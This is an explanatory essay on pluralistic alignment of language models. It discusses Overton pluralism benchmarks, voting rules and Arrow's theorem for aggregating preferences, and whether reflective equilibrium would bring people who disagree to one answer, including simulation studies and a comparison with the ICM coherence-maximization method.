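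A model can match the whole population without matching the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that reversed these figures would still get the overall figure of 50% right but be off by 60 percentage points for each group. Checking smaller groups would reveal the error, but their figures are less certain because they have fewer survey respondents.

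A model with *Overton pluralism* presents all the reasonable answers together. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies the public considers acceptable.) In the town, it would make the case for each option in one reply. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is some, though not conclusive, evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Coherence can't replace this test. The preference for poems about the sun was coherent, but a guide to reasonable opinion about poetry would not need to include it. A model also risks false balance if it gives a fringe view the same space as one with much better support.

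Poole-Dayan and colleagues built OvertonBench, which Mahbub and colleagues used, to measure this kind of pluralism. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the benchmark as 60 questions with people's free-text opinions, grouped into clusters of similar views. The judging model then rates how well a reply would represent each person. According to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that replies with better coverage of these views tended to be less politically neutral, so a bland, centrist reply doesn't necessarily score well.

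The meaning of "represent" also matters. The original benchmark measures whether one person would feel represented by the reply. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* changed the judge's instructions so that it checks whether the reply includes that person's view among others. A supporter of the tax cut might see their view included in a reply that covers all three options and still not feel represented by it.

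ICM's score doesn't supply any of these answers on its own. A developer could report every high-scoring labeling from many runs, which would at least show that there were several. But the scores don't measure how many people hold each view or whether that view is reasonable, so the developer would still need surveys and a standard of reasonableness.

### Choosing by vote

The town could also choose collectively, most simply by comparing the options two at a time and letting the majority decide. The hospital beats the school by 12 votes to 11, the school beats the tax cut by 13 to 10, and the tax cut beats the hospital by 15 to 8. Every voter has a coherent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, as they did when the town had three equal groups.

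Voting rules can break such a cycle, but they don't all break it in the same way. Conitzer and colleagues compare three:

- *Borda count* gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. The tax cut gets 25 points, the school 24 and the hospital 20.
- *Instant runoff* removes the option with the fewest first places, which is the tax cut with six. Four of its supporters then move to the hospital and two to the school, so the hospital wins by 12 to 11.
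- *Ranked pairs* drops the narrowest majority in the cycle, which is the hospital's win over the school. The remaining majorities put the school first, the tax cut second and the hospital last.

The voters and their rankings are the same each time, but each rule picks a different winner. If the three groups from the earlier example were exactly equal, all three rules would end in a tie.

ICM's score also acts as a voting rule, although nobody presents it as one. If a model's expectations matched these 23 voters exactly, the labeling with the highest joint probability would be the most common complete ranking: school, tax cut, hospital. Mutual predictability gives the same result here. This matches ranked pairs, but the two methods could disagree for a different population, as when a uniform minority outscored a larger but less uniform group.

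Conitzer and colleagues give another test that this hidden rule fails, which is that adding a nearly identical option shouldn't change the result. Suppose 52% of a dinner party prefer a Chinese restaurant and 48% an Indian one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, and its supporters split evenly between them. If only first choices count, the Indian restaurant now wins with 48% against 26% for each floor. If the Indian restaurant's supporters all prefer the same floor as their second choice, their ranking is also the most common complete ranking and has the highest mutual predictability. They think this problem could be common with chatbots, since many possible replies are almost the same. They add that some standard methods of training on human feedback implicitly use the Borda count, which also handles near-duplicates badly.

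No rule avoids every problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- it works for any set of individual rankings and always produces a transitive ranking;
- if everyone prefers A to B, so does the result;
- the result for A and B depends only on how people rank those two;
- no single person's preferences always prevail.

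In practice, voting rules usually give up the third condition. Some rules can still be better than others under Arrow's theorem, and a group can choose the one whose failures it minds least. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of this field, reports that the same kind of analysis shows when methods of learning from human feedback must fail.

A voting rule can be applied before or during training. In one proposal by Conitzer and colleagues, several people rank the possible replies to each prompt, and a voting rule combines their rankings before anyone trains the reward model. In another, a model predicts how a representative sample of people would rate each reply, and a simulated vote picks one. The second needs fewer human ratings but depends on the model's predictions about people, so it has the same problems as learning opinions from text.

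### The case for a single default answer

An assistant often has to act. It can describe three ways to spend the town's money, but to draw up the budget, it has to decide where the money goes. Wu and Bodhwani accept that combining preferences into one answer can be useful in such cases. Sorensen and colleagues note that random variation is unwelcome when people need tight control over a system's behavior.

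Separate assistants for separate groups would avoid some of these choices, but a government may need one system for all its citizens. Conitzer and colleagues also warn that AI systems with different goals could come into conflict.

A default is also less restrictive if users can change it. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests a recipe with meat until it learns that the user is vegan. A narrow default does that user little harm if the assistant can still adapt. Their experiment shows that training that strengthens a default can also make it harder to override, so developers should test separately whether the assistant still adapts.

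The strongest argument for choosing a default by a stated rule is that people can object to the rule. If the town uses the Borda count, supporters of the hospital can see that instant runoff would have favored them and argue for changing the rule. They can also ask who got to vote and whether the count was correct. With ICM, they would have to dispute a model's learned expectations and a random search, and nobody agreed to use either to make public decisions.

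A stated rule still contains value judgments. Suppose three people rate one reply 9, 9 and 1, and another 6, 6 and 6. Averaging favors the first reply, while a rule that counts only the lowest rating favors the second. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of rules between these two. People may also exploit a rule they understand. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one person honestly rates a reply 3 and two others rate it 6, for an average of 5. The first person can lower the average to 4 by reporting 0 instead. The median would prevent this because it is 6 either way.

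A single default also exposes everyone to the same mistakes. If thousands of schools, employers and public offices use one assistant, it may treat the same person unfairly in all of them. This is a reason to let institutions choose different defaults, at least where their decisions don't have to agree.

People could also vote on a few important questions, and ICM could hold those answers fixed while it labeled the rest, much as Mahbub and colleagues did with survey answers. The questions would need to be chosen carefully, because majority votes on related questions can contradict each other. Suppose three councillors agree that the town should build a hospital if, and only if, it is both needed and affordable. The first thinks it is both, the second thinks it is needed but not affordable, and the third thinks it is affordable but not needed. Majorities would vote that it is needed, that it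 is affordable, and that the town shouldn't build it. Holding all three answers fixed would give ICM contradictory labels. If the council voted only on need and affordability, the rule would require the hospital, even though two of the three councillors oppose it.

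## Whether reflection would bring people who disagree to one answer

Some philosophers think many disputes about values last only because people haven't thought them through, and that enough reflection would bring everyone to the same answer. If they are right, each of those disputes has one coherent answer, and asking people what they think today is a poor way to find it.

### Adjusting principles and judgments to each other

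The best-known account of such reflection is reflective equilibrium, a method the philosopher John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He built on an idea that Nelson Goodman had proposed in the 1950s for rules of inference. A person starts with judgments about what is right or wrong and looks for principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, the person revises whichever seems less convincing, and reaches equilibrium when the principles and judgments agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, this is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

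Rawls wanted people to start from their considered judgments, the ones they make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. He also let them discard judgments in which they have little confidence. A good enough argument can overturn even a considered judgment.

In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, a person finds principles that fit most of their existing judgments and revises the few that don't fit. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, they also consider rival principles and the arguments for and against them, and may change their mind completely. Norman Daniels, who developed the wide version in a 1979 paper, gave a large role to background theories, such as theories about what a person is or what morality is for. He required these theories to have some support beyond the judgments that led the person to a principle. Otherwise, the theories would add nothing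 to the case for that principle.

Nobody can consider every principle and argument, so any reflective equilibrium a real person reaches is temporary. A forum comment, *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, notes that philosophers usually use the term for this temporary state, while the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and others use it for a final, stable one, such as a person might reach after considering all possible moral arguments. People who hope for universal agreement mostly expect it in the final state, which nobody has observed.

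### Two people, two equilibria

Suppose Ruth and Omar disagree about whether the government should do more to reduce inequality. Ruth is most confident that no child should have worse prospects because her parents are poor, and Omar that it is wrong to take what someone has honestly earned. Each finds the other's judgment somewhat convincing, and both think it is acceptable for parents to leave their savings to their children.

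Ruth tries the principle that nobody should be worse off than others through bad luck. It explains her judgment about poor children but conflicts with her judgment about inheritance, because having rich parents is luck. She decides she was wrong about inheritance. Then a friend points out that talent is luck too. Ruth doesn't want to deny people all reward for their work, so she narrows the principle. She now thinks people may keep what they earn through effort, and the government should even out the rest. Her view is now coherent, and it implies Yes.

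Omar tries the principle that people are entitled to whatever they get through work, trade or gifts. It explains his judgment about earnings and permits inheritance, but it also implies that a rich town may let an orphan starve. He can't accept that, so he adds an exception for taxes that guarantee everyone food, shelter and schooling. He decides that unequal prospects above that minimum are unfortunate but not unjust. His country already provides the minimum, so his view, which is also coherent, implies No.

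Reflection has changed both their views. Ruth now accepts that some inequality is fair, Omar supports some taxes he might once have called theft, and they agree about the minimum. But they still give opposite answers to the original question.

The method's details could have pushed them further apart. If Omar had discarded every judgment he was unsure of, he might have dropped his concern for poor children before it could influence his principle. Joseph Raz objected to Rawls's rule for this kind of reason. He argued that low confidence means a judgment may not survive reflection, but doesn't justify leaving it out.

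T. M. Scanlon suggests that people in Ruth and Omar's position trace where their reasoning diverged, whether in their starting judgments, their revisions or the principles they considered, and ask at each point who made the better choice. This may uncover a mistake. For example, Omar may believe that most poor children in his country grow up to earn average incomes, and change his mind when he sees the figures.

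If people who disagree find no mistake in either view, Scanlon would say that both views may be equally justified. He calls this pluralism and denies that it is relativism, because the conclusion that two views have equally good support is an ordinary, objective judgment. That may be a good defense of the method, but it leaves the inequality question with two coherent answers.

### Reasons to expect agreement

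The philosopher Michael Smith argues in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances. On his account, what you have reason to do depends on what a fully rational version of you would want you to do. That version has no false beliefs, knows every relevant fact, and has made its desires coherent and unified. Smith points out that we argue about morality as if there were an answer to find, and that such arguments have sometimes led to wide agreement, as they did over slavery. He accepts that if fully rational people would not agree, there are no moral facts of the kind he describes.

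The history of moral agreement gives Smith some support, but it is hard to interpret. Some agreements came from correcting factual mistakes, which would help with Omar's beliefs about poor children but not with a difference between his values and Ruth's. Others came about partly because one side won a war or ran the schools.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would then act on the wishes that coincided. Yudkowsky hoped many would, because humans share much of their psychology and many of their quarrels rest on ignorance.

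He didn't assume that reflection would bring people to agree on everything. Where their extrapolated wishes conflicted or were too uncertain to predict, the AI was to leave the matter alone. He also wanted blocking an action to require less agreement than starting one, so a strong objection from a minority could outweigh a weak preference among the majority. If nearly everyone came to share Ruth and Omar's view of the minimum, the AI could help to provide it, but it would stay out of their remaining dispute.

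But if the AI does nothing about inequality above the minimum, Omar gets the policy he wanted, so doing nothing favors his side. Still, Yudkowsky's rule allows for questions that have no shared answer, whereas ICM labels every item it is given.

In his later work, Rawls hoped for a more modest kind of agreement, which he called an overlapping consensus. People with different religions and moral theories could each accept the same political principles for their own reasons. A Catholic and a utilitarian might both support freedom of worship, the Catholic because faith must be voluntary and the utilitarian because persecution causes misery. This agreement doesn't require them to hold the same set of values, and it may be all a society needs to make laws. It would give one answer to some contested questions and leave the others open.

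### Coherent people who would never agree

Critics of coherence theories have long objected that too many systems are coherent. Bertrand Russell argued in 1907 that one could build a consistent story in which the respectable Bishop Stubbs was hanged for murder. A system of values that puts lying above honesty can be coherent too. Richard Brandt argued against Rawls that believing something firmly at the outset doesn't make it credible, so reflective equilibrium might turn a set of prejudices into a coherent fiction.

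One reply is that starting judgments have some support apart from their consistency with each other. Catherine Elgin argues that commitments a person already finds tenable have a presumption in their favor, although reflection can overturn them. Almost nobody starts out thinking that lying is better than honesty, so the reversed system's only support is its consistency.

This is a good answer to invented systems, but it doesn't help with Ruth and Omar, because both of their systems grew out of judgments that real people hold. It may make their disagreement harder to resolve, since the more weight their starting judgments carry, the less reflection can move them. Michael DePaul's version gives those judgments no priority and allows for something like a conversion, in which a person reads Marx or Nietzsche and comes to see morality differently. Ruth and Omar could then move away from their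 starting points more easily, but where they end up may depend on which book they happen to read.

Sharon Street challenged Smith's claim more directly in a 2009 paper on what she calls ideally coherent eccentrics. One is a version of the emperor Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer and makes no mistake of fact or logic. Another is a man who doesn't care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. Many philosophers insist that these people have reasons to want something else. Street accepts that they don't, and that her Caligula therefore has reason to torture people. She adds that such a character would be very unlike any actual human being. If she is right, rational agents in general need not agree, but humans might still agree about a lot because they are already alike.

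Smith could reply that Caligula isn't fully rational, because a rational person would respond to the suffering of others. But this builds a value into the definition of rationality, and Omar could equally say that a rational person respects property. To settle the matter, Smith would need an account of good reasoning that excludes Caligula without assuming that suffering matters, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

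In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine someone whose considered judgments include a moral requirement to kill at random. This person could follow Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium without error and still believe in that requirement at the end. Kelly and McGrath conclude that people should start only from judgments they are justified in holding. But then something other than the method has to justify those judgments, and it may contribute more to justifying the final beliefs than the method does.

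Defenders have compared this person to a scientist with an unshakable commitment to creationism, whose bad conclusions don't discredit the scientific method. They also resist filtering out judgments in advance, because the filter would need moral assumptions, which reflection is supposed to test. I find the comparison only partly reassuring. Creationists and other scientists can examine the same fossils, but it is unclear what shared evidence people could examine when they disagree about values.

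Even one person might have several equilibria. Rawls acknowledged that where someone ends up could depend on both their initial judgments and the course of their reflection. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015) found that the order and framing of moral problems influenced professional philosophers, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. The wording problems that affect language models may therefore affect careful people too, although a philosopher who knows about such effects can try to correct for them.

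### Simulated reflection

Philosophers argued about convergence for decades without saying what a person does at each step. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) turned the method of reflective equilibrium into a procedure that a computer can run. A simulated person has a set of commitments and a theory, both drawn from a fixed pool of sentences. A list of valid arguments determines which sentences follow from which. The simulated person chooses the theory that best fits their commitments, then revises the commitments in light of the theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

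A score guides both steps. With the weights used in a later study by Andreas Freivogel, it is

score = 0.55 × account + 0.35 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

*Account* measures how well the theory fits the commitments. *Systematicity* is higher for theories with few principles and many consequences. *Faithfulness* measures how close the commitments stay to the agent's starting commitments, which therefore carry some weight, much as Elgin recommends.

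Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates this with three verdicts:

- a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages;
- a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five;
- a bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five.

The principle "one must let five die if saving them requires killing someone" explains two of these verdicts but contradicts the one about diverting the trolley. With the weights above, the agent adopts the principle and reverses that verdict. Someone who cared more about the verdict could have rejected the principle.

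Freivogel ran the model on 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments, each built from seven sentences and their negations, with two random sets of starting commitments for each. About half of the 26,000 runs reached a full equilibrium, where the commitments are exactly what the theory implies and no other combination of theory and commitments scores higher. Of the starting points that reached a full equilibrium, 77% led to only one. But when both starting points for the same set of arguments led to a single equilibrium, they led to the same one only 27% of the time.

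Agreement still increased. To measure it, Freivogel used Folke Tersman's distinction between systems of belief that are incompatible and those that merely differ. Two systems are incompatible if one implies that something in the other is false. They merely differ if one contains something that the other lacks. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% before reflection to 31% afterward, although 17% of the pairs that started out compatible became incompatible.

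In another test, Freivogel started the model from every possible set of commitments on each of 30 topics. On a typical topic, about 870 starting points reached a full equilibrium, and there were only 22 different equilibria among them. Reflection therefore ruled out many views, but it settled no individual question, because on all 30 topics every sentence was true in some equilibrium and false in another.

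Freivogel takes this as support for pluralism about justification and as an answer to critics who say that the method permits anything. Both conclusions seem fair. The exact percentages are a poor guide to real disputes, because random commitments probably vary far more than those of people who share a culture. On the other hand, a topic of seven sentences is very small, and Freivogel expects larger topics to produce more ties and more equilibria.

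*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models people who think about one case at a time. Each case is a string of answers to yes-or-no questions, and each principle consists of a typical case and a limit on how much other cases may differ from it. When an intuition conflicts with the principle, a person can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, move the typical case or change the limit.

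Suppose two people use four yes-or-no questions to judge whether an act of misleading someone was wrong: whether it was deliberate, did harm, betrayed trust and made a profit. They start with the same principle, that the typical wrong is Yes-Yes-Yes-No and that cases differing from it in at most one answer are wrong too. They then meet a case of No-Yes-Yes-Yes, which differs in two answers, and both feel that it is wrong. One person changes the typical case to No-Yes-Yes-No, and the other changes it to Yes-Yes-Yes-Yes. Each revision changes only one answer and accommodates the new case, but the two people now disagree about six of the 16 possible cases.

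Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten agents with five questions per case, which allows 128 nontrivial equilibria. They designed the model so that every agent would reach an equilibrium. When the agents began with different principles, each group reached close to ten different equilibria on average. Agents that began with the same principle still tended to diverge, and they diverged more when they had more intuitions, because each conflict between an intuition and a principle is another chance to choose differently.

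The agents came close to a shared equilibrium only when they had the same starting principle, habits of revision, ranking of features, number of intuitions and order of cases. Systematic intuitions, which all depended on one key feature of a case, helped only when the agents had few of them. Baumgaertner and Lassiter consider these conditions implausible for real people. They also argue that real people should find convergence harder than the agents did, because the simplifications favor the method.

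That last argument is open to doubt because the agents can never reopen a case once they have classified it. This rule guarantees that each agent reaches an equilibrium, but Rawls's method lets people revise earlier judgments. The agents also cannot talk to each other.

A follow-up by the same researchers, *Precedent and rest stop convergence in reflective equilibrium* (2024), let seven agents announce their verdicts. An agent used a neighbor's verdict mainly to break a tie between its own intuition and its principle. This time there was a correct principle, and the agents' intuitions pointed toward it. When every agent had an intuition about all 32 cases, the largest group that agreed always found the principle, with or without communication. When the agents had only three intuitions among them, the minimum, communication helped, especially if there were many copies of those intuitions.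 But even an agent in contact with all the others might not come to agree with them.

The researchers warn that when a group reaches agreement through precedent, a different order of announcements could have led it to a different answer. For contested values, the model's assumption that there is a correct principle is a bigger limitation. The model shows how people might find an answer together when their intuitions already favor it, but Ruth's and Omar's intuitions favor different answers.

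### Is coherence maximization a kind of reflective equilibrium?

Mahbub and colleagues say that reflective equilibrium motivates their approach. They interpret it to mean that a description of someone's values is valid because it is consistent as a whole, not because it is right on each question separately. Qiu and colleagues see reflective equilibrium as a description of where coherence optimization might end, and suggest that their work gives the idea a firmer basis by linking coherence to accuracy.

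Both methods revise a set of answers until the answers support one another, and neither treats any single answer as a foundation for the rest. A step-by-step comparison shows where the methods differ.

| | Wide reflective equilibrium | ICM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Judgments that a person holds on consideration | Eight random labels |
| What can change | Judgments, principles and background theories | Labels |
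| What counts as fitting together | Principles explain judgments, and arguments support principles | The model can predict each label from the others |
| Who decides on a revision | The person | The search, using the model's probabilities |
| What can reopen the result | A new case or argument | Another run |
| Who endorses the result | The person | Nobody |

ICM's items include no principles, but a developer could easily add them. Rawls later described equilibrium as agreement among judgments at every level of generality, so the items could include "breaking a promise is always wrong" alongside particular cases of broken promises.

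The difference between predicting an answer and supporting it is harder to remove. If Omar's views on taxes predict his views on gun control, ICM counts them as coherent. But if Omar noticed this pattern, he might wonder whether he had ever thought about gun control or had just absorbed his party's position. Reflection could lead him to give up one of the views that made his answers predictable.

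Daniels's demand for independent support raises a similar problem. Qiu and colleagues note that philosophers have debated whether beliefs in equilibrium may support each other, which some consider circular. They compare this debate to the difference between ICM's mutual predictability and their own sequential measure, which avoids counting the same support twice. But both measures take every probability from one model, so neither provides the independent support Daniels had in mind.

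ICM also has no counterpart to faithfulness, because its starting labels are random and there is no reason to stay close to them. The closest thing is the survey answers that Mahbub and colleagues fixed for three countries, which tied the result to something outside the model. But the search couldn't revise those answers, whereas considered judgments can be revised.

Whether a model could predict someone's reflective equilibrium depends partly on what an equilibrium is. *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* contrasts Rawls's partly psychological account with Daniels's deliberately non-psychological one. If equilibrium is a fact about psychology, a model could try to forecast what Omar would think after years of reflection, much as it forecasts survey answers. The existing tests don't measure this because they compare ICM's labels with survey answers that people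 usually gave without much reflection. A labeling that correctly anticipated how Nigerians would change their minds would score lower for every change.

On Daniels's account and most others, a person has to take part in reaching their own reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a principle or theory affects the equilibrium only if the person finds it persuasive. Nobody is persuaded of anything during a run of ICM. A group such as "Brazilians" also can't be persuaded the way a single person can. Philosophers have proposed public versions of the method that use surveys or interviews, but somebody still has to weigh the public's judgments against principles and defend the result.

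ICM could still help a person reflect. A developer could show Omar the labels the search produced for him, along with the answers that conflict with them, and ask which he wants to change. The search could then run again with his answers, and he could revise those too after seeing what followed from them. Mahbub and colleagues say their procedure for adding human answers can be repeated, but they ran only one round, using existing survey data. Repeating it with Omar himself would come much closer to what Rawls described. Ruth could do the same, but nothing in the procedure would make her final answers match his.
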